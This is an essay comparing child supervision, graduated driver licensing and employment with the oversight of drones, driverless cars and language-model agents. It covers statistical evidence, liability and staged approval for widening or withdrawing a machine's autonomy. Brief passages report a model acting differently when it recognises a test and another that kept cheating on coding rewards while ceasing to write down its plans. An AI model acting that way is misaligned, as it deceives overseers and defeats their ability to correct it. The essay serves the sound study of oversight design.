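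Surveys that cover only injured children are harder to interpret. *Injury incidence, determinants, and associated burden among children aged 0–17 years*, a survey in a Chinese province, found that a caregiver was present at 54% of injuries and was watching closely in 29% of those cases, or about 16% of all injuries. To judge how well watching protects children, one would also need to know how much time they spend under a close watch without getting hurt.

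Proximity and continuity matter to a machine's supervisor for the same reason, which is time. Suppose a danger takes *h* seconds to turn into an injury, the adult needs *r* seconds to reach the child, and she looks up every *T* seconds. If *h* is longer than *r* and the difference is shorter than *T*, her chance of preventing the injury is

(h − r) / T

If a toddler needs ten seconds to reach a hot pan, and a parent three seconds away looks up every two minutes, the parent has about a 6% chance of stopping the child in time. Moving to within one second of the child raises the chance only to 7.5%, while looking up every 20 seconds from the original distance raises it to 35%. A parent 15 seconds away will be too late even if she never looks away.

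Remote supervisors often can't intervene in time, however closely they watch. If a car's mistake will cause a crash in five seconds and its supervisor needs ten to understand the scene, constant watching won't prevent the crash. The surveying drone, by contrast, gave its operator six minutes to object, so checking its screen every three minutes is enough even if she needs a minute to respond. Before a company pays people to watch a machine, it should check whether they could act in time. If they couldn't, the machine needs its own safeguards.

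Some safeguards for children and machines don't depend on anyone paying attention. According to *Stages of development and injury patterns in the early years*, the most effective way to prevent an injury, in principle, is to keep the child away from the hazard, for example with a gate at the top of the stairs. A no-fly zone does the same for a drone.

Supervision can also work by changing how the child behaves. School-age children take fewer risks when a supervisor is nearby. In a study of home injuries that Morrongiello and Schell describe, girls whose parent looked in from time to time were hurt as rarely as girls whose parent watched constantly, but boys whose parent looked in were hurt as often as boys left alone for long periods. An ordinary drone is like the boys in that its software doesn't fly more carefully when someone is watching a screen, so checking on it helps only if the check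 catches a problem.

A language-model agent may react to being watched, which makes the checks harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during a test that it thought it was being tested. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its supervisor will overestimate how well it behaves the rest of the time.

Keeping someone or something close enough to supervise can itself create danger. In a study of farm injuries, a third of the injured children had been under what would normally count as adequate supervision, but the adult near them was working beside machinery or animals. Similarly, an operator who keeps a drone within sight to watch it may make it fly over the people around her.

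Parents also adjust how closely they watch to suit the child. Morrongiello and Schell report that children with very intense behaviour had more injuries needing medical care only when their parents supervised them loosely. Researchers disagree, though, about whether knowing a child well can replace watching. The same doubt applies to a supervisor who decides she need not watch a drone because she has read its rules. She can't learn from the rules whether its fuel gauge is working.

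### What parents know and how they find out

As children get older, parents move from watching them to having a general idea of what they are doing. *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?* calls this a shift from supervision to monitoring. Many studies found that teenagers whose parents knew more about their activities got into less trouble, and researchers advised parents to keep better track of their children.

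Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, objected that those studies measured what parents knew, not how they learned it. They studied 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. The parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them, and this disclosure was more closely linked to low delinquency than any other source of knowledge was. Stattin and Kerr concluded that tracking and surveillance were not the best advice for parents.

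Later work has complicated this. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, note that only one item in the Swedish questionnaire asked whether the teenager was willing to tell, so some of the disclosure may have been reluctant. Teenagers also manage what their parents learn. They may share something because they want help, tell only part of the story, or wait to be asked.

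The evidence on whether it helps for parents to ask questions is mixed. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* found that parents' questions and teenagers' disclosure each increased the other within the same family. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, which covers several countries, found that questions and disclosure were correlated at any one time, but that questions did not predict later disclosure after controlling for other aspects of parenting. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* reports that questions can make matters worse for teenagers who are adventurous or get on badly with their parents. But one American study found that mothers' questions were associated with a fall in delinquency among young teenagers who had a lot of unsupervised time.

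*Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* raises a more basic objection, that researchers gave up on monitoring too early because they assumed it could help only by informing parents. Monitoring might also help directly. A boy who expects his father to ask where he has been may stay away from certain places, even if his father never learns anything.

A drone's supervisor also depends heavily on disclosure. A map shows her where the drone is, but she usually learns its goal and its reasons only if the drone reports them. Her advantage over a parent is that engineers can require the drone to report every change of goal and keep a log that she can compare with its movements. A drone has no privacy to protect and won't resent being questioned. When it fails to report something, the cause is usually an omission in the design, as when the underwater vehicle's control software lost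 track of its motion and reported nothing.

Machines that learn from rewards can, like teenagers, learn to stop disclosing misbehaviour. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall note that it does not help when parents react angrily to a child who admits to misbehaving. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found something similar in a language model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it went on cheating but stopped writing them down. This could happen without anything like fear of punishment, because training simply favoured whatever earned more reward. The practical advice in both cases is to avoid punishing the report. A company that scores a drone's software on how rarely it announces a change of goal may reduce the announcements without reducing the changes.

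### Learner drivers

Graduated driver licensing lifts restrictions on new drivers in stages. A learner may drive only with an experienced adult in the car. In the intermediate stage the driver may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence removes these limits. New Zealand introduced such a system in 1987, and American states followed from the mid-1990s.

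Graduated licensing reduces crashes among the youngest drivers. A 2011 Cochrane review, which pooled results from many places, found that crashes per head among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year. An American study by Masten, Foss and Marshall, also from 2011, found that fatal crashes among 16-year-olds were 26% less common under strong programmes than where there was no programme. Among 18-year-olds they were 12% more common, and across ages 16 to 19 there was no clear difference. Some of the 18-year-olds may have had less practice, or put off getting a licence until the restrictions no longer applied to them.

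Restricting a learner driver can reduce harm while the restriction lasts but leave the driver with less experience when it ends. For a drone that learns from its own flights, a ban on night flying prevents accidents at night but also keeps it from learning to fly in the dark. When the ban ends, even two years of daytime flights may be of little help at night. Engineers can partly avoid this by training the software in simulation or on data from other drones, which is harder to arrange for a teenage driver.

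Learners crash very rarely while an adult sits beside them, but the first months of driving alone are among the most dangerous in a driver's life. The supervised record reflects the learner and the adult together, and it doesn't show how often the adult's warnings prevented a crash. Similarly, the crash record of a self-driving car tested with a human driver at the wheel means little unless the company also counts the times the human took over and works out what would have happened otherwise.

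Regulators already license driverless cars in stages, but that does not show that the stages make the cars safer. The measured safety benefit of staged licensing for teenagers comes from comparing places and years with different rules. It may depend on how teenagers behave when they drive late at night with friends in the car, and software does not share that behavior.

Graduated licensing also has almost no rules about goals. A 16-year-old on an intermediate licence may set out for the library and go to the beach instead, as long as she is home in time. The licence limits the conditions in which she drives, much as an approved operating area does for a self-driving car. Families have their own rules for changes of goal, such as "phone if your plans change", but no crash statistics show whether those rules work.

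### Who pays, and who is to blame

Sections 831 to 833 of the German Civil Code cover three kinds of supervision. A separate law, the Road Traffic Act, covers vehicles.

| Who or what caused the harm | Who normally pays | Main way to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| An employee at work (section 831) | The employer | Show careful selection and supervision |
| A child (section 832) | Whoever has the duty to supervise, usually the parents | Show proper supervision |
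| An animal (section 833) | The keeper | Show due care, but only for a working animal |
| A motor vehicle (Road Traffic Act, section 7) | The vehicle's keeper | Show that the cause was force majeure |

Employers and parents also escape liability if the harm would have happened even with proper supervision. The supervision required depends on the child. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on two boys, aged five and seven, who had scratched parked cars. It considered a check every 15 to 30 minutes normally enough for a five-year-old playing outside, and said a normally developed seven-year-old could play there without such regular checks.

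If the same rule applied to machines, a company that supervised its drone properly would owe nothing to someone the drone injured. The victim might then get nothing, since a drone has no money. Vehicle law avoids this by making the keeper liable without fault, whoever or whatever was driving. Germany has raised the maximum payment for deaths and injuries in accidents caused by a self-driving function from five million to ten million euros. German aviation law also holds a drone's keeper liable without fault. These rules are clearly better for the victim than the one for parents.

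Software agents fit this model less well because they usually have no registered keeper. A new European directive on product liability does treat software as a product, and it applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

Paying compensation is different from deserving blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". People can fairly be held responsible for something only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it, but once a machine has changed its own behaviour through learning, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. If it causes harm, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

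Parents, like people who supervise these machines, can't predict everything their charges will do, but people still blame them for leaving a five-year-old alone with matches. They blame the parents for poor supervision, not for the fire as if they had lit it. If the parents were careful and the child still started a fire, many people would say that nobody was to blame. In 2007, Robert Sparrow used a related comparison to make the problem of assigning responsibility look worse. He likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to be fully responsible but are not fully responsible themselves.

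Sven Nyholm replied to Matthias in 2018 that the people who supervise a self-driving car, by monitoring and updating it, are responsible as the senior partners in a joint activity. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because people have more ways to hold one another to account than Matthias allowed for.

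Much of the disagreement is about how precisely someone must foresee a harm. Nobody at Cruise could have foreseen that particular crash in San Francisco, but a careful engineer could have foreseen that the software would sometimes misjudge a collision and that moving afterwards might be dangerous. If foreseeing the kind of accident is enough, the gap is small for fallback goals that people chose in advance, but larger for an agent that makes up its own subgoals.

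There is also a danger of blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for how a human operator can take the blame for a system she barely controlled. A remote agent who gives a wrong answer after seeing a few seconds of poor video could easily be blamed this way, even though she didn't choose the question, the camera or the number of cars she had to help. A parent usually has far more control over the conditions in which a child plays, so the standards for parents would be too harsh for the agent but might be about right for her employer.

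### Where the comparison fails

Cars that run the same software share its faults, whereas children differ from one another. Suppose a certain arrangement of traffic cones confuses the software, and each car meets it once in 1,000 days. A family with one car might never see the problem, but a company with 3,000 cars will see the same mistake about three times a day. Advice about supervising one child does not cover this, because a parent who finds out that one teenager brakes too late learns nothing about other teenagers. Shared software also has an advantage, since engineers can correct the fault in every car at once.

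An update can also make the supervisor's knowledge out of date. Parents know their child from years of experience, and a child changes little overnight. A drone's operator may have learned over six months that it turns for home with 29% of its fuel left. Then new software changes how it weighs its motives overnight, and the next morning it turns at 14%. The drone looks the same, so she has no reason to suspect a change unless somebody tells her.

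Parents also rely on sharing a child's motives. A father can guess that his daughter ran into the road to fetch her ball, because he knows what it is like to want something and forget the traffic. Such guesses can fail with a machine. Powell and colleagues warn that their naval agent may choose to shelter from a storm partly because of where a helicopter is. A child would not connect the two, so a parent would not think to check. Looking up the numbers a machine used may be a better way to understand it than asking "what would I have done?"

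Supervising a child also has a different purpose from supervising a machine. Parents let a child climb a tree even though she may fall, because she needs to learn to judge risks and independence is good for her. They would be failing her if they kept her under constant supervision into adulthood. On any ordinary view, today's drones gain nothing from independence. It matters only when it helps people, such as by finding survivors sooner or demanding less of an operator's attention. A supervisor can therefore restrict a machine to a short list of permitted goals for as long as she likes, and she doesn't owe it a chance to learn from mistakes that would hurt other people.

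A machine's supervisor may also use methods that no decent parent would use on a child. She can read the machine's entire memory, and can copy the machine, run the copy through 10,000 invented emergencies and then delete the copy. If she imitated parents too closely, she would give up some of her best tools.

### A horse or a new employee

Some engineers prefer to compare a self-driving vehicle to a horse. Frank Flemisch and colleagues set out this "H-metaphor" in a NASA report in 2003, and Flemisch later worked on versions of it for cars. A rider can control the horse closely with a tight rein, or loosen the rein and let it find its own way. Each can also feel through the reins what the other is about to do. A horse has goals of its own, including staying alive, and will usually refuse to walk off a cliff.

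The horse-and-rider model suits shared control better than the parental one, because control passes back and forth gradually and the rider notices a change at once. If a car's steering wheel begins to pull gently towards an exit, the driver can tell that the car is about to leave the motorway. But the model depends on constant physical contact, which an agent in Michigan who helps dozens of cars in Texas doesn't have. It also doesn't cover explanation, since a horse can't tell its rider why it stopped.

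Employment is a better comparison for language-model agents, because a new employee can explain himself. He gets instructions in words, may question them, and has to act sensibly in situations they don't cover. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared instructions for machines to employment contracts. No contract can list everything an employee should and shouldn't do. A machine that has only a written instruction to carry boxes across a room as fast as possible may knock over a vase in its way. An employee given the same instruction will walk around the vase, because he knows without being told that his boss wouldn't want it broken.

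The employer's ordinary precautions carry over fairly well to agents. She can give a new agent access only to the files it needs, require a second signature for large payments, and ask for a written handover when one agent takes over from another. Her sanctions carry over badly. An employee who might lose his job has a reason to stay within his limits even when nobody is checking. Shutting down an agent stops it from making more mistakes, but the threat of shutdown can't be relied on to make it more careful, and might instead give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

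## When to widen or withdraw a machine's freedom

An employer usually gives a new employee more freedom after some months of good work, and a machine's supervisor may want to do the same. The supervisor first has to know how much they can infer from a period of good work.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drone has revised its goal *n* times, and someone has checked every revision and found no fault. If the drone's true fault rate is *p* and the revisions are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at

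p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a drone makes n revisions without a fault, the 95% upper bound on its fault rate is about 3/n, because a drone with a higher rate would have shown at least one fault more than 95% of the time. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Three hundred sound revisions therefore support a fault rate below 1%, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 needs 300,000. At five revisions a day, one drone would take 164 years to make that many, and 100 drones with the same software would take about 20 months.

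A single fault in n revisions raises the upper bound on the fault rate to about 4.7/n. One fault in 300 revisions therefore shows only that a drone's fault rate is below 1.6%.

Real records are often weaker evidence than *n* independent trials would be. If all 300 revisions happened during ten storms, and in each storm either all of the drone's revisions were faulty or none were, the record amounts to ten trials and the bound is 26%. Missed faults also weaken the evidence. If the reviewer notices only half of the faults, 300 apparently sound revisions support a fault rate below 2%, not 1%.

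### Proving road safety by driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same mathematics to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more people per mile, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death.

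That is the easiest test, because it assumes that the cars never fail. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers.

| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, without a single failure, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
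| To measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets have grown since 2016, and 3,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's fleet, could cover that distance in five months at the same pace. But they would still need about 17 years to cover 11 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

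Government Technology reports that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the statistical upper bound on the death rate would be three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. The mileage is far more useful for judging injury and crash rates, because injuries and crashes happen often enough to measure.

### What the record leaves out

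Goal revisions are harder to count than miles travelled, because they differ in the goal the machine drops, the goal it adopts and the event that triggers the change. A drone with five goals can switch between them in 20 ways. Showing a fault rate below 1% for each switch would take 6,000 sound revisions, 300 per switch.

A machine's goal revisions won't be spread evenly across situations. Suppose a drone has made 300 revisions, all sound, of which 290 were returns for fuel and ten were responses to a lost radio link. At 95% confidence, the record puts an upper limit on the fault rate of about 1% for the returns and 26% for the lost links. If the drone has never met a helicopter in its path, the record gives no limit for that case. A supervisor who widens the drone's freedom because all 300 revisions were sound is relying mostly on how it handles fuel.

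A machine that can change its goals has more ways to respond to a new situation than a fixed-goal machine does, and its new goal may lead it into situations its record doesn't cover. Using a machine in more places adds to the problem. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as it expands to 15 American cities and more.

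A software update can make a machine's earlier safety record irrelevant even if its surroundings stay the same. According to NHTSA, the fault that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses affected software released on or after 20 August 2025. The fleet had passed 100 million miles the month before. The timing suggests that an update introduced the fault, but schools also reopen in August, so an older fault could have gone unnoticed over the summer. Either way, the 100 million miles did not guarantee that the cars would stop for school buses in September.

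### Trusting a machine's dispositions

If a machine's record can't cover every situation, its supervisor needs another reason to trust it. Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, ask when soldiers could trust a near-future weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, responds to changes in context and makes plans that go beyond its immediate goal.

Roff and Danks distinguish two kinds of trust. People trust a kettle because it behaves predictably, without needing to know why. Soldiers trust one another partly because they understand each other's values, beliefs and dispositions, so they can rely on a comrade even when they can't predict exactly what he will do. Roff and Danks argue that soldiers can't have the first kind of trust in an autonomous weapon, because it has to respond to battlefield conditions that nobody can list beforehand. A weapon as predictable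 as a kettle would hardly be autonomous. Soldiers would therefore need the second kind of trust, but the ways armies buy weapons and train and deploy soldiers give those soldiers little chance to develop it.

One objection is that the second kind of trust doesn't suit machines. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of its behaviour without attributing intentions or morality to it. But RUSI thinks trust also depends on command structures, training and the purpose for which people use the machine, not on performance alone.

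A more serious objection is that a supervisor learns a machine's dispositions largely from its behaviour, so the limited record is still a problem. If she concludes from 300 flights that a drone "puts survivors first", she is generalising from the situations in those flights. This objection is weaker for a machine like M-ARTUE, the simulated rover controller described earlier, because engineers can read its motives and calculate what it would do in a new situation. It is strongest for language-model agents, whose dispositions nobody can read this way.

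Roff and Danks also seem to ask for more predictability than supervision needs. An operator can't foresee every detour her drone will take, but she can know that the drone will never enter a no-fly zone and will always turn back when it reaches its fuel reserve. She can accept a lot of uncertainty within such limits. Their argument is much harder to answer for weapons, where choosing the wrong target within the limits may kill someone.

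A more modest version of their point still holds, which is that testers should check what a machine prioritizes as well as how often it succeeds. Lyons, Clark and colleagues, in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, recommend judging trustworthiness partly by training people with the machine in realistic scenarios and showing them its goals, its limitations and the basis of its analysis. A scenario in which two goals conflict, such as when an aircraft detects a survivor's signal just as its fuel runs low, can teach a supervisor more than another 50 routine flights.

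Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity, which includes putting the team's goals before one's own. They tried this in a simulated maze, where an agent might stop to collect tokens while its teammates looked for the exit. Such an agent can be capable and predictable and still let the team down. The combined score for the three qualities moved up and down a "ladder of trust" during the mission, as the researchers had assumed. A maze with four simple agents is only an illustration, but it suggests that a supervisor should score them separately, because a drone that flies badly needs better software or training, while one that flies well towards the wrong goal needs tighter limits.

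### Approval in stages

London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that regulators extend a driverless car's freedom through stages of approval like those for new drugs. They argue that in both cases people introduce something new into a complicated environment without fully knowing when or why it works.

Developers would begin with simulations and closed tracks, looking for the conditions in which the car fails. They would then test it on real roads under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and moving to harder ones. In the last stage, trained engineers would supervise the car in ordinary traffic and log every intervention so the regulator could measure its reliability. Approval would cover only the conditions in which the car had met the regulator's benchmarks, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

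London and Danks would approve an "ensemble", meaning the hardware and software together with the conditions in which the developer expects the car to work. A delivery lorry that drives between a freight terminal and a few depots is one ensemble. If the company sends the same lorry, with the same software, to any address in the city, it becomes a different ensemble and needs a new evaluation. They consider a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" fairly uninformative because it leaves out where the car drove.

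London and Danks accept that their scheme would slow development, but they think the delay is worthwhile, as it is for drugs. Unlike patients in a drug trial, other road users have not agreed to take part in the last stage. London and Danks accept that this is a real ethical problem, but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, so it is better to have a regulator who can stop it. They admit that companies might come to dominate the regulator, and leave aside whether any government would create one.

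The comparison with drugs is weakest for updates, because a company may change a car's software several times a year, while an approved drug remains the same substance. London and Danks want a new evaluation after any change to the ensemble. If each evaluation took six months, the cars would nearly always run old software and urgent repairs would have to wait, so retesting has to be in proportion to the change.

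California already has a similar scheme. Since 2018 its Department of Motor Vehicles has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. It approves the roads, speeds and weather for each company's cars, much as London and Danks propose. But it relies largely on companies to certify that their own cars are safe, and they routinely update the software of approved cars without applying again. London and Danks would give the regulator all the test data and the power to demand changes.

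California can also return a company to an earlier stage. When the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, it let the company go on testing with a driver. Stages give a regulator an option between ignoring a fault and banning a company outright.

### How programmers loosen their control of agents

Language-model agents have no such permits, and their users mostly decide how much freedom to give them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval.

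New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it about 750 times do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's study, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

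The two trends are consistent if experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. Doing so would move the agent from level 3 to level 4 on the pilots' authority scale. That may be a sensible way to save attention. According to a later Anthropic report, people were using Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, which would mean many approvals if they had to approve each step.

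The figures don't show that the extra freedom was deserved. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle, but it earns more when people use them more, and it chose what to measure. Users interrupt only when they notice something, so a count of interruptions misses the mistakes nobody noticed.

Some of the increase may not reflect growing trust. Anthropic cautions, in text reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), that users may be changing a default setting that never suited them. The people with 750 sessions are also only those who kept using the product. Suppose 20 out of 100 new users approve everything automatically, nobody changes habits, and 50 of the 80 cautious users give up on the product. The share of automatic approvers then doubles to 40% (20 of the remaining 50) without anyone coming to trust the agent more. Researchers would have to follow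 the same people over time to rule this out.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an independent study, asked developers what would make them give a coding agent more autonomy. About two thirds of the answers mentioned reliable work, and 59% mentioned keeping the agent within limits, seeing what it is doing, or being able to undo it. Developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand.

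If a user approves whatever the agent proposes, the agent already has more authority than its settings indicate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests ways to detect this, such as measuring how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one. A more direct test is to plant seriously wrong proposals among the real ones, with software that blocks them before they do harm, and see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers miss them, their record of approvals should count for very little in deciding whether to widen the agent's freedom.

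A supervisor can widen or withdraw an agent's freedom for only part of its work. In the survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), developers wanted strict control over some files and actions and much lighter control over others. *Hedwig* proposes an agent that learns these preferences from a developer's responses, with limits that the surrounding software enforces rather than leaving them to the model to interpret. This could spare developers many questions, but if a tired user approves everything, the agent will learn to stop asking.

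### The school-bus recall

Withdrawing a machine's freedom should be easier than granting it, because a supervisor can act on a single serious fault. In practice, withdrawal can be slow, as Waymo's experience with school buses shows.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars whose software could make them drive past a stopped school bus. Nobody had to bring a car in, because the company had already updated all of them by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The NTSB records that Waymo notified the regulator of the recall on 10 December.

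By then Austin's school district had counted 19 violations. In a letter of 20 November, it said that five had happened that month, after updates meant to solve the problem. In one case a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). In a message to the company, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, but she did not order it to stop.

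More violations followed, including the one on 12 January after an agent's wrong answer. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. According to The Straits Times, the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

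Waymo's case for carrying on was that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the violations involved a collision, and that its cars do better than human drivers. If that is true, taking them off the road near schools could put children at slightly more risk from the cars that replace them. But the claim needed evidence that people outside the company could check, and the district was asking for only a small restriction, limited to certain places at certain times of day.

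The rule of three gives a rough idea of what eight months without citations would prove. If "thousands" means 3,000 encounters a week, the roughly 22 school weeks between late March and early November would include 66,000 encounters. If all of them had been lawful, the violation rate would be below about 1 in 22,000. But a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it, so the real bound is looser, and any software changes during those months would loosen it further.

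Waymo withdrew freedom more quickly for other faults. In 2026 it found that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. It restricted freeway driving while engineers looked for the causes. According to its recall report to NHTSA, it began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. When cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing a repair, according to a letter from NHTSA. In both cases it restricted only the driving connected with the fault. A ban on driving near schools at certain hours would have been a similar measure.

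### Holding a model back before release

A developer can also withhold freedom from a language model by not releasing it if it exceeds its authorised scope in internal tests.

A model that can revise its own goals sometimes does so without authorisation or breaks its constraints, and even a low rate matters when many people use it. If customers gave it a million tasks a day and it exceeded its scope in one of every 10,000, it would do so 100 times a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 tests without a violation, and those tests are weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

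Withholding a model is much easier than withdrawing one after release, because customers don't yet depend on the withheld model. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, so withholding a model doesn't remove all the danger. A model that is too unreliable for the public also needs tight limits inside the company.

### A checklist for one drone

The drone that surveys the flooded district, for example, must currently get approval before it leaves its assigned streets to look at a possible survivor. Its operator is considering moving this one goal to level 4, which would let the drone notify her and then go unless she stopped it. This would apply only in daylight, in light winds and within 500 metres of the assigned streets. The no-fly zones and the fuel reserve would not change. She estimates that an unsound detour wastes about ten minutes of searching,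 so she can tolerate one unsound detour in every 100.

Before she agrees, she could ask for this evidence:

| Evidence | Requirement | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Record in the field | 300 proposed detours in these conditions, one per flight, all sound | A fault rate below 1% |
| Quality of the review | Reviewers catch at least 90% of the bad proposals planted among the real ones | A bound of 1.1% at worst, allowing for missed faults |
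| Conflicts between goals | 300 faultless simulated runs each with low fuel, a wrong fuel gauge, a lost link and a helicopter nearby | The drone's priorities, as far as the simulator is realistic |
| Stopping the drone | 60 surprise drills in which the operator reads the notice and stops the drone in time | Late stops in fewer than 5% of cases |

At two flights a day, the field record takes at least 150 days to collect. Five drones with the same software could collect it in 30, but only if they fly in different places and weather, since one storm could cause the same error in all five.

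She should also decide in advance what will reduce the drone's freedom, because after months of good results she may be tempted to explain away a fault.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One unsound detour | The drone asks before every detour again |
| A change of goal without a notice | It asks before every change of a user-specified or delegated goal |
| Entry into a no-fly zone, or use of the fuel reserve for searching | All drones with that software stop flying until engineers find the cause |
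| Reviewers miss more than 10% of planted errors | Their recent approvals no longer count, and each of them gets fewer drones to review |
| Night, strong wind or a different district | The drone keeps flying but has to ask |

After one unsound detour, the drone needs a total of 474 reviewed detours with no second fault to bring the bound back below 1%. The operator should not restart the count from zero. If she did so after every fault, a drone with a fault rate of 1.5% would eventually produce 300 sound detours in a row by chance, after about 6,100 attempts on average, and she would widen its freedom.

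After a software update, engineers should run the sensor recordings from the old detours through the new software and examine every decision that differs. They should also repeat the simulated conflicts and check on a real drone that the notice and the stop command still work. If the update changes how the drone detects survivors, measures fuel or weighs its goals, the field count starts again and the drone goes back to asking permission. This includes new camera software, because the drone uses its camera to find survivors. A new layout for the operator's screen doesn't restart the count, but the operator will need new drills because she may take longer to find the notice.

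Old recordings can't replace new flights, because they show only how the new software reacts at the start of each situation. If the drone had chosen differently, it would then have seen different things. A repair also needs to be tested in the situation that caused the fault, which for Waymo's cars would have meant a long series of tests with stopped school buses. The operator can still install an urgent repair the same day and let the drone keep flying while it builds up a new record, provided it requests approval before each detour.
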